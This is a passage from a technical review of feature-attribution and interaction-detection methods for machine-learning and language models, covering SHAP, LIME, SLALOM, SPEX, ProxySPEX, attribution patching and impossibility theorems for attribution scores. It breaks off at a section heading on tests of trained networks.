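Carmichael and Scheirer then trained models with a known additive structure on real data. On three tabular datasets, SHAP's error was at most 0.003, measured as a cosine distance (0 means the scores have exactly the right proportions), while LIME's ranged from 0.062 to 0.949. For a network that recognised handwritten digits by combining pixels in pairs, SHAP's error was 0.049 and LIME's was 0.253. They answer the question in their title with a nuanced "no", and add that these methods should do worse on ordinary neural networks, which contain more interactions, of higher order.

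However, the study adds up the scores of interacting features before testing them, so the test cannot capture the ambiguity between AND and OR. Exact Shapley values for a group add up to the group's contribution (relative to its average), however strongly the features interact. SHAP's errors must therefore come from approximations such as sampling the masks. The study shows that scores are harder to estimate when features interact, but it does not measure what correctly estimated scores leave out.

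*InstaSHAP* gets closer to measuring this. It proposes training an additive model, which sums a separate function of each feature, and comparing its accuracy with the original model's. If the value function were additive for every input, the original model would be a sum of one-feature functions, and an additive model could match it. A persistent gap in accuracy is therefore evidence of interactions.

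On a dataset of hourly bicycle rentals, an additive model left 17.4% of the variance unexplained, compared with 6.6% for a neural network. The time of day affects demand differently on working days than at weekends, which an additive model cannot express. An additive model with some low-order interactions left 6.2% unexplained.

The gap was much larger for photographs. A ResNet-50 correctly classified 65.0% of bird photographs among 200 species, while a model that summed the contributions of separate image patches classified 33.2% correctly. Letting patches interact within three-by-three blocks raised this to 46.8%. The rest of the gap may come from interactions between distant patches or among many patches, though *InstaSHAP* acknowledges that a better-designed additive model might narrow it. The test also gives one result for a whole dataset, so the explanation of a particular photograph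 could be better or worse than that result suggests.

### Can a transformer add?

Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, argue that the structure of transformers makes it hard for them to add up contributions from individual tokens. Suppose a sentiment model should add 1.5 to the log-odds of "positive" every time the word "perfect" appears. Attention averages one vector per token, with weights that always sum to 1. If the text contains only the word "perfect", repeated, all the vectors are identical, so their average is the same whether the word appears once or ten times. The next layer therefore receives the same input, and the output cannot rise with the number of repetitions.

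Leemann and colleagues use this to prove that transformers, with any number of layers, cannot represent any additive function of their tokens except trivial ones, such as a constant or a function of the first token alone. The proof assumes that the model has no information about token positions, which real transformers do have. A real model could in principle compute the text's length and undo the averaging, but they argue that a network of reasonable size could not learn to do this for all possible texts.

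To test this, the researchers generated texts averaging 15 words from a vocabulary of ten words with fixed weights. They trained BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 to predict labels that depended only on the sum of the weights. The transformers' outputs stayed almost constant however many times "perfect" was repeated, while a simple fully connected network came close to the correct sums. SHAP scores for BERT and GPT-2 were too high when the word was repeated a few times and too low when it was repeated many times.

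These results are weaker evidence against LIME and SHAP than the paper's title suggests. The test inputs were off-distribution, because a random text from this vocabulary almost never consists of one word. More importantly, the proof depends on comparing texts of different lengths. If an explanation method replaces removed words with a filler token, the length stays fixed, and an average over a fixed number of tokens is a sum divided by a constant. The argument therefore applies mainly to methods that delete tokens. Even for those methods, an explanation only has to be additive over the masked versions of one text, not over all texts.

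Leemann and colleagues propose a different surrogate, SLALOM (Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model), which imitates the averaging. It gives each token a value $v_i$ and an importance $s_i$, and predicts

$$\text{log-odds} = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

A token's value is the output it would produce on its own, and its importance determines how much that value counts when other tokens are present. For example, "great" might have a value of 3 and an importance of 2, and "the" a value of 1 and an importance of 0. Together they give $0.88 \times 3 + 0.12 \times 1 = 2.76$, so adding "the" to "great" slightly lowers the output from 3 to 2.76.

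In tests that removed up to ten random tokens from a text, SLALOM predicted the change in output with up to 70% less squared error than its closest competitor. Part of this advantage may come from the training data, because this version of SLALOM was fitted to texts with a few tokens removed, like those in the test, whereas LIME and Kernel SHAP normally also use masks that remove most of the text. On a standard benchmark that uses only the ranking of the tokens, SLALOM and SHAP tied, with an average score of 0.032 across the three models.

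SLALOM can represent redundancy but not every kind of interaction. If A and B both have a value of 1, the prediction is 1 with either or both, which is an OR. But a weighted average cannot be higher than its largest value, so two tokens that do nothing on their own cannot produce an AND. It also cannot represent a model that scores "not" and "bad" as negative on their own and "not bad" as positive. The paper acknowledges that its scores do not cover the meaning of phrases.

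### The order of interactions in large language models

In *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured how many words typically interact in open language models, including Qwen3-8B, Phi-4 and Gemma-3-12B. They masked the words or phrases of a prompt in every possible combination and split the log-odds of the next token into the effects of AND and OR interactions. Between 50 and 150 interactions per prompt were enough to match the model's outputs closely.

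Lou and colleagues also compared pairs of models on the same prompts. Interactions shared by both models tended to involve few words and mostly raised the score of the predicted token. Interactions specific to one model tended to involve more words, and their positive and negative effects largely cancelled out. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* found a similar pattern when it made small changes to a prompt's template. Low-order interactions, which involve few words, changed least, and high-order ones changed most.

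Both papers conclude that the models' complex patterns are less reliable than their simple ones, but some of this instability may come from how the effects are calculated. The effect of a pair of words combines four outputs with alternating signs, while the effect of eight words combines 256. If every output shifts slightly and independently, the typical error is twice the size of one shift for a pair and 16 times for eight words. High-order effects would then look unstable and differ between models even if the models used complex and simple patterns equally reliably.

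The order of an interaction also depends on how interactions are defined. An OR of ten features is a single OR interaction of order 10. A method that allows only AND interactions needs 1,023 of them to describe the same function, at every order from 1 to 10 and with alternating signs. Lou and colleagues allow both kinds, and *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* (2023) explains that learned parameters determine how each output is divided between the AND and OR parts. Since Lou and colleagues choose the split that makes the interactions sparse, the small number they find is partly a result of the method. The small number is still informative, because a function with no structure would need far more interactions under any split.

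Fourier coefficients are better suited to comparing orders, because each one averages over all the masks and errors affect every order equally. Butler and colleagues cite several studies in which a small number of mostly low-order coefficients reproduced a model's outputs well. In their own experiments, additive surrogates stopped improving as the number of masks grew, while surrogates with interactions kept improving. They also cite earlier tests in which SHAP scores, used as a surrogate, had an R² below zero, so always predicting the average output would have been more accurate. Large language models therefore seem to rely mostly on interactions among a few features, which single-feature scores miss.

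### A score as a summary

One can reply that a single-feature score is only meant to be a summary. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, compare explanations to statistics such as the mean and the median. Neither captures the skew of a distribution, but economists still find both useful for describing incomes because everyone understands what they leave out. On this view, explanations are supposed to lose information, so the fact that AND and OR have the same Shapley values is not an objection to Shapley values.

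This is a good defence of summaries in general, but Bordt and colleagues do not think it justifies most feature scores. A statistic is useful if it answers a specific question. "Which features are important?" is too vague, and different methods give such different answers that they cannot all be measuring the same thing. Bordt and colleagues also note that people commonly misread a score of zero as meaning that a feature is irrelevant. In the XOR model, both features have Shapley values of zero, although they alone determine the output.

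Single-feature scores are enough for some more precise questions. Leave-one-out correctly shows the effect of removing one feature and leaving the rest alone, whatever interactions the model contains. A lawyer who wants to know whether a model would have given the same answer without a certain paragraph needs nothing more, provided the text that replaces the paragraph is reasonable. Shapley values show how to divide an output among features if those that act together share the credit equally. Both methods can also help to choose which features to examine first, and SHAP's tie with SLALOM suggests that additive scores can rank tokens well even when they predict the size of changes badly. *InstaSHAP* criticizes SHAP but still calls it a very useful approximation of first-order effects.

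Single-feature scores are not enough when a question concerns several features at once. Suppose a lending model rejects an applicant if either the postcode or the surname suggests a certain ethnicity. If both do, removing either one doesn't change the decision, so each gets a leave-one-out score of zero, and an auditor who relied on these scores would clear the model. Removing both together would expose the problem with only one more query, but the auditor has to know which two features to remove. There can be many pairs to choose from. For example, an image with 196 patches has 19,110.

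## Finding interactions in models with hundreds of inputs

An input with 100 features has about 79 million subsets of one to five features, and any of them could be an interaction. Nobody can test them all, because each test requires running a language model. Since 2025, researchers have been able to find the largest interactions in inputs with hundreds of features by assuming that only a few subsets matter.

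### Scoring every subset

An interaction index scores sets of features in the way that the Shapley value scores single features. Many indices, as Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, explain, build on a difference between outputs. For two features $i$ and $j$, and a set $T$ of other features that stay in the input, the difference is

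$$\Delta_{ij}(T) = f(T \cup \{i,j\}) - f(T \cup \{i\}) - f(T \cup \{j\}) + f(T)$$

The difference is zero when the two effects add. When $T$ is empty, it equals the pair effect described in the previous section. In a larger input, the difference can vary with $T$, so the index averages it over every possible $T$. The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices differ only in the weights of this average.

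Faith-Shap instead extends the regression behind Kernel SHAP. Its surrogate has one coefficient for every set of features up to a chosen order, and a set's coefficient counts only when the mask keeps all its members. For order 2, the surrogate is

$$\hat f(S) = b_0 + \sum_{i \in S} b_i + \sum_{\{i,j\} \subseteq S} b_{ij}$$

and the fit weights the masks as Kernel SHAP does. A variant called Faith-Banzhaf weights all masks equally.

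The number of coefficients grows quickly with the number of features and the size of the interactions. With 20 features and interactions of up to five, there are about 21,700. With 512 words and interactions of up to three, there are 22 million. The regression has to consider all of them, even if nearly all are zero. The benchmarks available when Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) wrote *SPEX* covered at most 20 features. In their tests, they could compute second-order indices on inputs of up to 63 features, but third-order ones only up to 31 and fourth-order ones only up to 15.

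### SPEX: masks from an error-correcting code

SPEX (Spectral Explainer), released in February 2025, finds large interactions without listing the candidates. It assumes that the value function is sparse, meaning that nearly all its Fourier coefficients are close to zero, and that the large ones involve few features. Kang and colleagues then treat the search as a problem from telecommunications. The identity of an interaction is a message, the model's outputs are a noisy signal, and an error-correcting code recovers the message. The method has five steps:

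1. Draw eight random masks and combine them in every possible way, which gives 256 masks. A combined mask keeps a feature if an odd number of its component masks keep it. Query the model on all 256.
2. Compute the Fourier transform of the 256 outputs. This gives 256 sums, and each of the model's $2^d$ coefficients belongs to exactly one of them. If few coefficients are large, many sums will contain just one large coefficient.
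3. Choose a group of features, flip them in all 256 masks (so that kept features are removed and removed ones are kept), and query the model again. A coefficient changes sign if its interaction includes an odd number of the flipped features. Repeat this with other groups.
4. Use the pattern of sign changes in each sum to work out which interaction its large coefficient belongs to.
5. Subtract that coefficient wherever it occurs. This may leave another large coefficient alone in a sum, so decode again until nothing new appears.

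A small example with seven features, numbered 1 to 7, shows how sign changes identify a feature. Three groups are flipped in turn: 1, 3, 5 and 7; then 2, 3, 6 and 7; then 4, 5, 6 and 7. Feature 5 is in only the first and last groups, so its coefficient changes sign when those groups are flipped but not when the second is. No other single feature has this pattern, but the pair of features 1 and 4 does. Distinguishing pairs and larger sets takes more groups. SPEX needs roughly $5\log_2 d$, which it takes from a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code.

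The smaller coefficients in a sum act as noise and can make a sign change look like its opposite. With the settings in the paper, decoding is guaranteed to work if the order of the interaction plus the number of wrong signs is at most five. The guarantee therefore allows two wrong signs for an interaction of three features, but none for an interaction of five.

SPEX repeats the whole design with three independent sets of random masks. An input with 93 to 215 features needs 40 flips, so the total is 3 × 256 × 41 = 31,488 queries. One with 974 to 1,992 features needs 43,008 queries. Ten times as many features therefore require only about a third more queries.

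The result is a surrogate that adds up the coefficients SPEX found, each with a plus or minus sign that depends on the mask:

$$\hat f(S) = \sum_{T \in K} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\,\hat F(T)$$

Here $K$ is the set of interactions found. Any interaction index, or the Shapley values, can be computed from this surrogate without further queries.

### What SPEX finds

The paper's running example is the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Single-feature methods give both "never" and "fails" positive scores, as if each word were praise on its own. SPEX assigns an effect to the pair, which matches how the double negative works, since masking "never" alone turns the sentence into a criticism.

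A longer example uses an altered version of the trolley problem, in which the trolley is heading away from five people and pulling the lever would do nothing except possibly strain your muscles. Asked whether it is true that you should not pull the lever, GPT-4o mini wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave the most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley". Kang and colleagues plausibly suggest that the model was reacting to the wording of the famous original problem, but they did not test this by rewording the puzzle.

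The researchers did run such a test on Llama 3.2 3B, which answered correctly only 11.8% of the time. SPEX assigned a negative effect to many words in the last sentence, which is about not having stretched, even though that sentence gives another reason not to pull the lever. When the researchers deleted it, accuracy rose to 20.8%. This is better evidence than the match with a familiar story, because the explanation pointed to a surprising change and the change affected the model as predicted.

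The main test measured how well each surrogate predicted the model's output on 10,000 new random masks per input. The table gives the average R². DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, classified the film reviews. Llama 3.2 3B answered the questions in HotpotQA and DROP, a reading test that requires counting and arithmetic. The last column gives the best exhaustive index that Kang and colleagues could run.

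| Data and number of features | SPEX | LIME | SHAP | Best exhaustive index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.67 | −0.25 | 0.90 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 | – |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 | −1.09 | 0.84 |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.59 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 | – |
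| DROP, 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.43 | −5.29 | – |

For the longest reviews, SPEX used an average of 82 coefficients, far fewer than the number of words, and still beat LIME. Its lead was much smaller on the DROP passages, where its surrogate captured only half of the variation.

SHAP's R² falls below zero partly because its scores must add up to the output for the intact input, whereas the test masks remove about half the features. Some of the error probably also comes from estimating up to 2,047 scores at once. The negative values mean that SHAP scores predict the model's output poorly on heavily masked text, but the scores may still divide the credit for the original output correctly.

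Kang and colleagues also checked the interactions against the sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary to answer each HotpotQA question. SPEX recovered more of these sentences than third-order Faith-Shap or Faith-Banzhaf. In one example with 128 sentences, its strongest three-way interaction consisted of exactly the three marked sentences. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026), which assesses several interpretability methods, objects that such annotations are flat lists. They show which parts matter, but not whether the model needs all of them or any one of them, and an interaction is supposed to add that information. The paper also criticises SPEX for not leading to hypotheses about how to improve a model's reasoning, though the deleted trolley sentence is a small counterexample.

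### ProxySPEX: reading interactions off decision trees

Tens of thousands of queries is a lot for a large model. In May 2025, Butler and colleagues, some of whom worked on the earlier method, published ProxySPEX, which replaces the specially designed masks with ordinary random ones. It queries the model on these masks and fits gradient-boosted trees to the outputs. These are small decision trees, each correcting the errors left by the ones before it. The trees serve as a proxy for the model, and their Fourier coefficients can be calculated exactly without querying the model again.

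The calculation starts at the end of each branch. At a split on feature $i$, let $v_0(T)$ be the coefficient of $T$ in the branch where $i$ is absent, and $v_1(T)$ its coefficient in the branch where $i$ is present. The coefficients of the combined tree are

$$F(T) = \frac{v_0(T) + v_1(T)}{2}, \qquad F(T \cup \{i\}) = \frac{v_0(T) - v_1(T)}{2}$$

A tree for AND can first split on A, output 0 if A is absent, and otherwise split on B to output 0 or 1. The split on B has a constant of 0.5 and a coefficient of −0.5 for B. Combining this with the 0 from the other branch gives the AND coefficients from the previous section: 0.25 for the constant, −0.25 for A, −0.25 for B and 0.25 for the pair.

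ProxySPEX adds up each coefficient across all the trees and keeps the largest totals. About 200 were enough to preserve the fit's accuracy on the film reviews and a set of captioned photographs. A final regression adjusts the values of the kept coefficients if doing so improves the fit.

Decision trees are good at finding an interaction when its parts also have effects of their own. A tree makes the split that reduces its error most, so if feature A is useful alone, the tree will split on A and then find the interaction between A and B. In an XOR, neither feature is useful alone, so splitting on either one doesn't reduce the error. ProxySPEX therefore assumes a hierarchy, in which large interactions contain smaller ones that are also large.

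To test this, Butler and colleagues ran SPEX on 20 film reviews and 20 captioned photographs until its surrogates reached an R² above 0.9. They took the interactions with the largest coefficients, removed one feature at a time from each, and checked whether the remaining set also had one of the largest coefficients. On average, it did more than 80% of the time. However, this measure is lenient, because single features always pass if the constant is among the largest coefficients. If the 100 largest coefficients are the constant, 60 single features and 39 pairs, the average reaches 80% when the pairs pass only about half the time. The trees did poorly, as expected, on artificial functions with ten five-way interactions and nothing smaller.

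The more convincing evidence is that the trees predict well. Butler and colleagues compared ProxySPEX with LASSO, an additive regression that pushes most coefficients to zero, on film reviews, HotpotQA, DROP and the captioned photographs. LASSO is the surrogate whose R² levelled off, as mentioned above. ProxySPEX's R² was about 15–25% higher on average. ProxySPEX also matched SPEX with about a tenth of the queries. It was only about three times faster than SPEX for DistilBERT and five times faster for the image-and-text model CLIP, because fitting the trees also takes time.

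### Are the interactions those of the model or of the trees?

ProxySPEX reports the interactions of its trees. If the trees are wrong about the model, so is the explanation. Thies and colleagues address this with ProxySHAP, which splits each interaction score into two parts:

$$\phi_S(f) = \phi_S(\hat f) + \phi_S(f - \hat f)$$

ProxySHAP calculates the first part exactly from the trees, using a faster method. It estimates the second part, the interaction in the trees' errors, with a weighted average over the same queries. Across 54 datasets, including tables, images and text, ProxySHAP had lower error than ProxySPEX, and often far lower.

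The correction doesn't always help. For interactions of order $k$, the variance of the estimate grows roughly in proportion to $d^{k-1}$ divided by the number of queries. On 32 tabular datasets, the correction reliably improved single-feature scores and, with enough queries, pair scores, but it could make higher-order scores worse. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 features, or when the number of queries is far above $d^{k-1}$. For triples in a 512-word prompt, $d^{k-1}$ is about 262,000, so no realistic number of queries would correct the trees' errors on such interactions.

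### The number of queries

Butler and colleagues set the number of masks to $\alpha\, d \log_2 d$, with $\alpha$ between 2 and 8. At the highest setting, one explanation of a 512-word text takes

$$8 \times 512 \times 9 = 36{,}864$$

queries, compared with 513 for leave-one-out. The standard SPEX setting would take 39,168 for the same text, so the tenfold saving applies to reaching a given accuracy and not to the totals in every experiment. Even at the lowest setting, ProxySPEX takes 9,216 queries. If each prompt is about 700 tokens long, the highest setting means processing roughly 26 million tokens to explain one answer. The queries can run in parallel, since the masks don't depend on earlier outputs, but this saves only time.

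The easiest way to reduce the number of queries is to use larger features. Dividing the same text into 32 sentences would require 1,280 queries at the highest setting, but the explanation could no longer show the interaction between "never" and "fails". Some applications have few features to begin with. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) uses SPEX with only 100 to 500 queries to choose which interactions to include in simple models of tabular data. These choices can be checked, because a badly chosen interaction doesn't improve the simple model's predictions.

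### A good fit on half-masked prompts

A random mask keeps each feature with a probability of one half. For a text of 512 words, 95% of such masks keep between 234 and 278 words. Nearly all the ProxySPEX queries, most of the SPEX queries, and nearly all the masks in the R² tests therefore replace about half the words with a placeholder. People don't write such texts, and the intact text that needs explaining lies far outside the range the tests cover.

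Replacing words with placeholders can inflate R². Suppose a classifier ignores the words and becomes more negative as the number of placeholders grows. A surrogate that gives every word the same small positive coefficient will predict its outputs almost perfectly, although none of the words matter. The methods could also find real interactions between placeholders, for example if the classifier reacts to two in a row. Missingness bias then appears in the explanation as structure, and a better surrogate reproduces that bias more accurately.

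The tests can also miss interactions that matter for the intact text. Suppose a model gives a certain answer only if 20 particular words are all present, and the other words have small effects that add up. Only about one random mask in a million keeps all 20 words. A surrogate without this interaction would get a nearly perfect R² on 10,000 test masks and still be wrong about the original text. An AND of many features has tiny Fourier coefficients for the same reason. The low orders that SPEX and ProxySPEX find therefore result partly from how they sample masks. Reporting R² separately for lightly masked texts would show how much this matters in practice.

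*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026), which studies how fine-tuning changes interactions, also found that interactions in language models are sparse, with only a small fraction of them large. But the evidence that SPEX and ProxySPEX work on long inputs comes from small models. The largest language models in their accuracy tests had 8 billion parameters according to the main text of the ProxySPEX paper, but 3 billion according to its appendix. GPT-4o mini, whose size OpenAI has not published, was used for only one puzzle.

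### Interactions and the wording of a prompt

*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* tests larger models, 50 open ones with up to 72 billion parameters, but on much shorter inputs. It measures how interactions between the words of a multiple-choice question change when the surrounding template changes in trivial ways, such as "Answers" becoming "ANSWERS". Its method queries the model with every possible mask, so even a 13-word input, a question about which animal does not lay eggs and its options, takes 8,192 queries.

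In that question, the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61. The interaction between "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" went from 0.52 to −0.06. When changing the template altered a model's answer, about half of the large interactions reversed sign and less than 7% stayed about the same. Even when the answer stayed the same, most of the large interactions changed considerably.

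The paper summarises this instability in a score that is 0 if no interaction changes and 2 if all of them reverse. The most stable model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scored 1.27. If every interaction kept its sign, that score would correspond to a more than fourfold change in size. Larger models were more stable than smaller ones from the same family, and adding a worked example to the prompt also increased stability.

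A list of interactions may therefore apply to only one formatting of the prompt. Running the method on several equivalent templates and keeping only the interactions that recur would guard against this, but it multiplies the number of queries. Some of the instability may also come from the alternating sums discussed in the previous section, which Kang and colleagues avoided by using Fourier coefficients in SPEX. The paper on prompt sensitivity mentions SPEX and ProxySPEX as ways to reduce the computation it requires, and using them would also help show how much of the instability comes from the models.

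### Matching the prediction or matching its neighbours

Interactions make an explanation longer, so most methods keep only some of them. Zhang, He and colleagues (2022), in *Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations*, prove that methods that simplify this way cannot guarantee both efficiency and consistency. They call an explanation efficient if its surrogate gives the model's exact output for the input being explained, and a method consistent if it gives the same surrogate for every masked version of that input.

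In their example, an AI system recommends 4 units of insulin for a patient with three positive test results, and its explanation gives the results weights of 1, 1 and 2. The doctor asks what the system would recommend without the third result and expects 2 units. The system recommends 3, and its new explanation gives the remaining two results weights of 1.5 each. The two explanations contradict each other, even though the weights in each add up to the recommended dose.

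The proof is short. If one simple surrogate matched the model on every mask, then the model itself would be that simple function. A model too complex to be its own explanation therefore rules out an explanation that is simple, efficient and consistent. Zhang and colleagues also give a version with numbers. Divide the masks into groups and give each group its own surrogate. Let the total error measure how far the surrogates are from the model, and the total inconsistency how far they are from their average. Then

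$$\text{total error} + \text{total inconsistency} \;\ge\; \|f - g^\dagger\|$$

where $g^\dagger$ is the best single surrogate of the permitted kind. The bound follows from the fact that a detour can't be shorter than the direct route.

When a model computes the AND of two features, SHAP's additive surrogate matches it on the intact input and the empty one but is off by 0.5 on the two masks that keep only one feature. The best additive fit is off by 0.25 on all four masks. Adding a term for the pair removes the errors in both cases, because the surrogate can then represent the model exactly.

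The theorem doesn't give the size of the error for a real model or show that adding interactions always helps. Zhang and colleagues measured the squared error in all Fourier coefficients up to third order. Second-order Faith-Shap had a lower error than SHAP on ImageNet photographs divided into 16 segments (0.43 compared with 2.02), but a higher error on film reviews divided into sentences (15.5 compared with 1.4). Their own method, which fits interactions of up to three features with LASSO, had the lowest error on both datasets (0.25 and 0.17), but the comparison may favor it because both the method and the error measure weight all masks equally.

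Like this last method, SPEX and ProxySPEX produce one surrogate for all masks, and its prediction for the intact input need not match the model's actual output. A simple precaution is to report the difference between the two.

### Removing attention heads instead of words

The same methods can explain a model in terms of its internal parts, such as attention heads. Each layer of a transformer contains several heads, which compute separate weighted averages over the tokens. If each head is a feature, and removing it means setting its output to zero, then $f(S)$ can be the model's accuracy on a set of questions when only the heads in $S$ are active.

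Butler and colleagues pruned attention heads from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested it on questions about American history. They took three neighbouring layers at a time, 96 heads in total, and measured accuracy on 120 questions for 5,000 random sets of heads, which took about two and a half hours. They then used the surrogates from ProxySPEX and LASSO to decide which heads to keep, and tested the pruned models on the remaining 111 questions. ProxySPEX's choices gave higher accuracy than LASSO's choices or the best of 5,000 random ones. Interactions accounted for a larger share of the variation in later layers, especially interactions between heads in the same layer.

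This is a stronger test than R² because it measures how the model performs with the chosen heads removed, which is what someone pruning a model wants to know. But the experiment covers only one subject and one model, and with 111 questions, the standard error of each accuracy is four to five percentage points.

An additive method can be enough when the task is to find the few attention heads that a skill such as arithmetic depends on. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, did this in Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They removed random sets of heads, fitted a LASSO to the resulting accuracies and treated interactions as noise. Removing as few as five of the heads they found reduced performance on the skill by up to 60%, while unrelated tasks were largely unaffected. The method needed up to 50 times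 fewer evaluations than removing heads one by one, and Bair and colleagues report that it is substantially more efficient than ProxySPEX on comparable tasks.

The two results are compatible because removing five heads leaves the model almost intact, and the effects of small changes to a complex function often roughly add up. Pruning removes many heads at once, so performance also depends on whether the remaining heads can work without them. Bair and colleagues found that the model performed poorly when they kept the important heads and removed most of the others, so the important heads depend on the rest of the network.

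Researchers who study the internals of models often replace a component's activity instead of setting it to zero. In activation patching, they run the model on two similar prompts, copy the activity of one component from one run into the other, and measure the change in the output. This requires a separate run for every component. Attribution patching is a cheaper approximation that multiplies the change in activity, $\delta$, by the gradient of the output. It is exact only if the output responds linearly. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error as

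$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \text{higher-order terms}$$

where $H$ contains the second derivatives of the output with respect to the component's activity.

Zhang and Wang found that this error depends mainly on how the rest of the network responds, so looking at the curvature of the component alone is not enough to correct it. The curvature of the component and that of the rest of the network differed by a factor of 2 to 66 and were almost uncorrelated. Calculating the second-order term through the whole network takes about three times as much computation as a single gradient. In GPT-2, including this term moved a head with the seventh-largest true effect from 27th to 12th in the estimated ranking.

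The improvement varied by model and task. The error figures here cover the five components with the largest true effects and are given as a share of the range of true effects. When Llama-3.1-8B had to choose the right name to complete a sentence, one correction reduced the error from 19.8% to 8.4%, and splitting the change into five smaller steps reduced it to 3.5%. For factual questions with Gemma-2-9B, the error fell only from 60.8% to 56.9%. With the small model Pythia-410M, a single correction on the name task overshot and raised the error from 22% to 47%, and it took five steps to reduce it to 18%.

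This correction improves each component's individual score. Patching two components together adds the term $\delta_i^{\top} H_{ij}\,\delta_j$, which is approximately the difference $\Delta_{ij}$ that defines a pairwise interaction. Zhang and Wang leave out these terms. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads and therefore 523,776 pairs of heads. Butler and colleagues considered only 4,560 pairs in each group of three layers, but their experiments could not detect interactions between heads in distant layers.

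## What a score can and cannot show about a model's behaviour

People often use importance scores to predict how a model would respond to a change. If income has a positive score, they expect a higher income to raise the output, and if its score is near zero, they expect income not to matter. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP scores cannot guarantee such predictions for models as flexible as neural networks, even if the software computes every score exactly. The paper cites a study of cancer trials in which researchers took a Shapley value near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival.

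### Completeness and linearity

The theorem covers every method whose scores are complete and linear. Both properties involve a baseline, the distribution from which the method draws its replacements. The baseline may be the training data or a single input, such as a black image.

Scores are **complete** if they add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline:

$$\sum_i \phi_i = m(x) - \mathbb{E}[m(X)]$$

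Scores are **linear** if, for any additive model $m(x) = \sum_i m_i(x_i)$, feature $i$ gets the same score as it would if $m_i$ were the whole model.

SHAP has both properties when it uses the off-manifold value function. So does Integrated Gradients, a method that averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input to the actual one (it is complete only for suitably smooth models). Together, the two properties determine every score of an additive model:

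$$\phi_i = m_i(x_i) - \mathbb{E}[m_i(X_i)]$$

The score compares the function's value at $x_i$ with its average over the baseline. Predicting the effect of a small change requires the slope at $x_i$, which the formula does not include.

### Three models with the same score

Suppose there is one feature, the input is $x = 0$, and the baseline values −1 and 1 are equally likely. Three very different models then get the same score.

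| Model | Output at 0 | Average output over the baseline | Score | Effect of a small increase in $x$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $m(x) = x$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | output rises |
| $m(x) = -x$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | output falls |
| $m(x) = 0$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |

Models that behave identically near an input can also get opposite scores. Suppose a model equals $x$ up to 0.1 and then climbs in a steep straight line to 11 at $x = 1$. Its average over the baseline is (−1 + 11)/2 = 5, so its score at $x = 0$ is −5, even though the output rises everywhere. If the steep part is on the left instead, so that the output is −11 at $x = -1$ and 1 at $x = 1$, the score is 5. Both models equal $x$ near zero.

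Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this works in general. For any behaviour in a small range around $x_i$ and any score, a rich enough class of models contains a model with both. Such a model can ignore all the other features, which gives them scores of zero, and its function can bend outside the small range so that its baseline average gives the chosen score. The bends can be made of straight lines, and standard neural networks of reasonable size can reproduce any function made of straight pieces. The baseline must also have some weight outside the small range, but a single training example there is enough.

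### Why no rule beats guessing

Suppose someone wants to use the scores to decide whether a model responds to a feature near $x$. Let $h(\phi)$ be the probability that their rule answers "yes" when it sees the scores $\phi$. Bilodeau and colleagues judge the rule by its worst case in each group of models:

- **Specificity** is the lowest probability of a correct "no" among the models that do not respond.
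- **Sensitivity** is the lowest probability of a correct "yes" among the models that do.

The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

for any rule that uses only complete and linear scores. The proof takes one model from each group, built so that their scores are identical. The rule must then answer "yes" with the same probability $t$ for both. It is right about the first model with probability $1 - t$ and about the second with probability $t$, so the two worst cases cannot add up to more than 1. Tossing a coin also achieves a total of 1, without looking at the scores. The same argument applies to the question of whether the output rises or falls.

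"No better than guessing" therefore describes what the scores can guarantee. A medical test's specificity is an average over healthy patients, but specificity here is the result for the least favourable model. A rule could be right about 99% of the networks people actually train and still do no better than a coin flip by this standard.

### How often the sign is wrong

To get closer to typical performance, Bilodeau and colleagues averaged over simple models of the form $m(x) = ax^n - x$, where the power $n$ is fixed and at least 2, and $a$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution. At the input $x = 1$, with a baseline over which $X^n$ averages between 0.5 and 1, the score and the slope have opposite signs for a quarter to a half of the models.

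With $n = 2$ and baseline values of −0.8 and 0.8, for instance, the score is $0.36a - 1$ and the slope is $2a - 1$. Their signs differ when $a$ is between 0.5 and about 2.8, so using the score's sign to predict whether the output rises or falls gives the wrong answer for 31% of models. Always answering that the output falls would also be wrong about 31% of the time.

The result is less general than stated, because the proof assumes that the baseline values average zero and the statement omits this condition. With $n = 2$ and a single baseline value of 0.9, the signs would differ in only about 1% of models. That baseline is close to the input, so the score mostly reflects the model's behaviour near the input. SHAP normally uses the whole training set as its baseline, which includes many values far from the input.

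### Tests on trained networks

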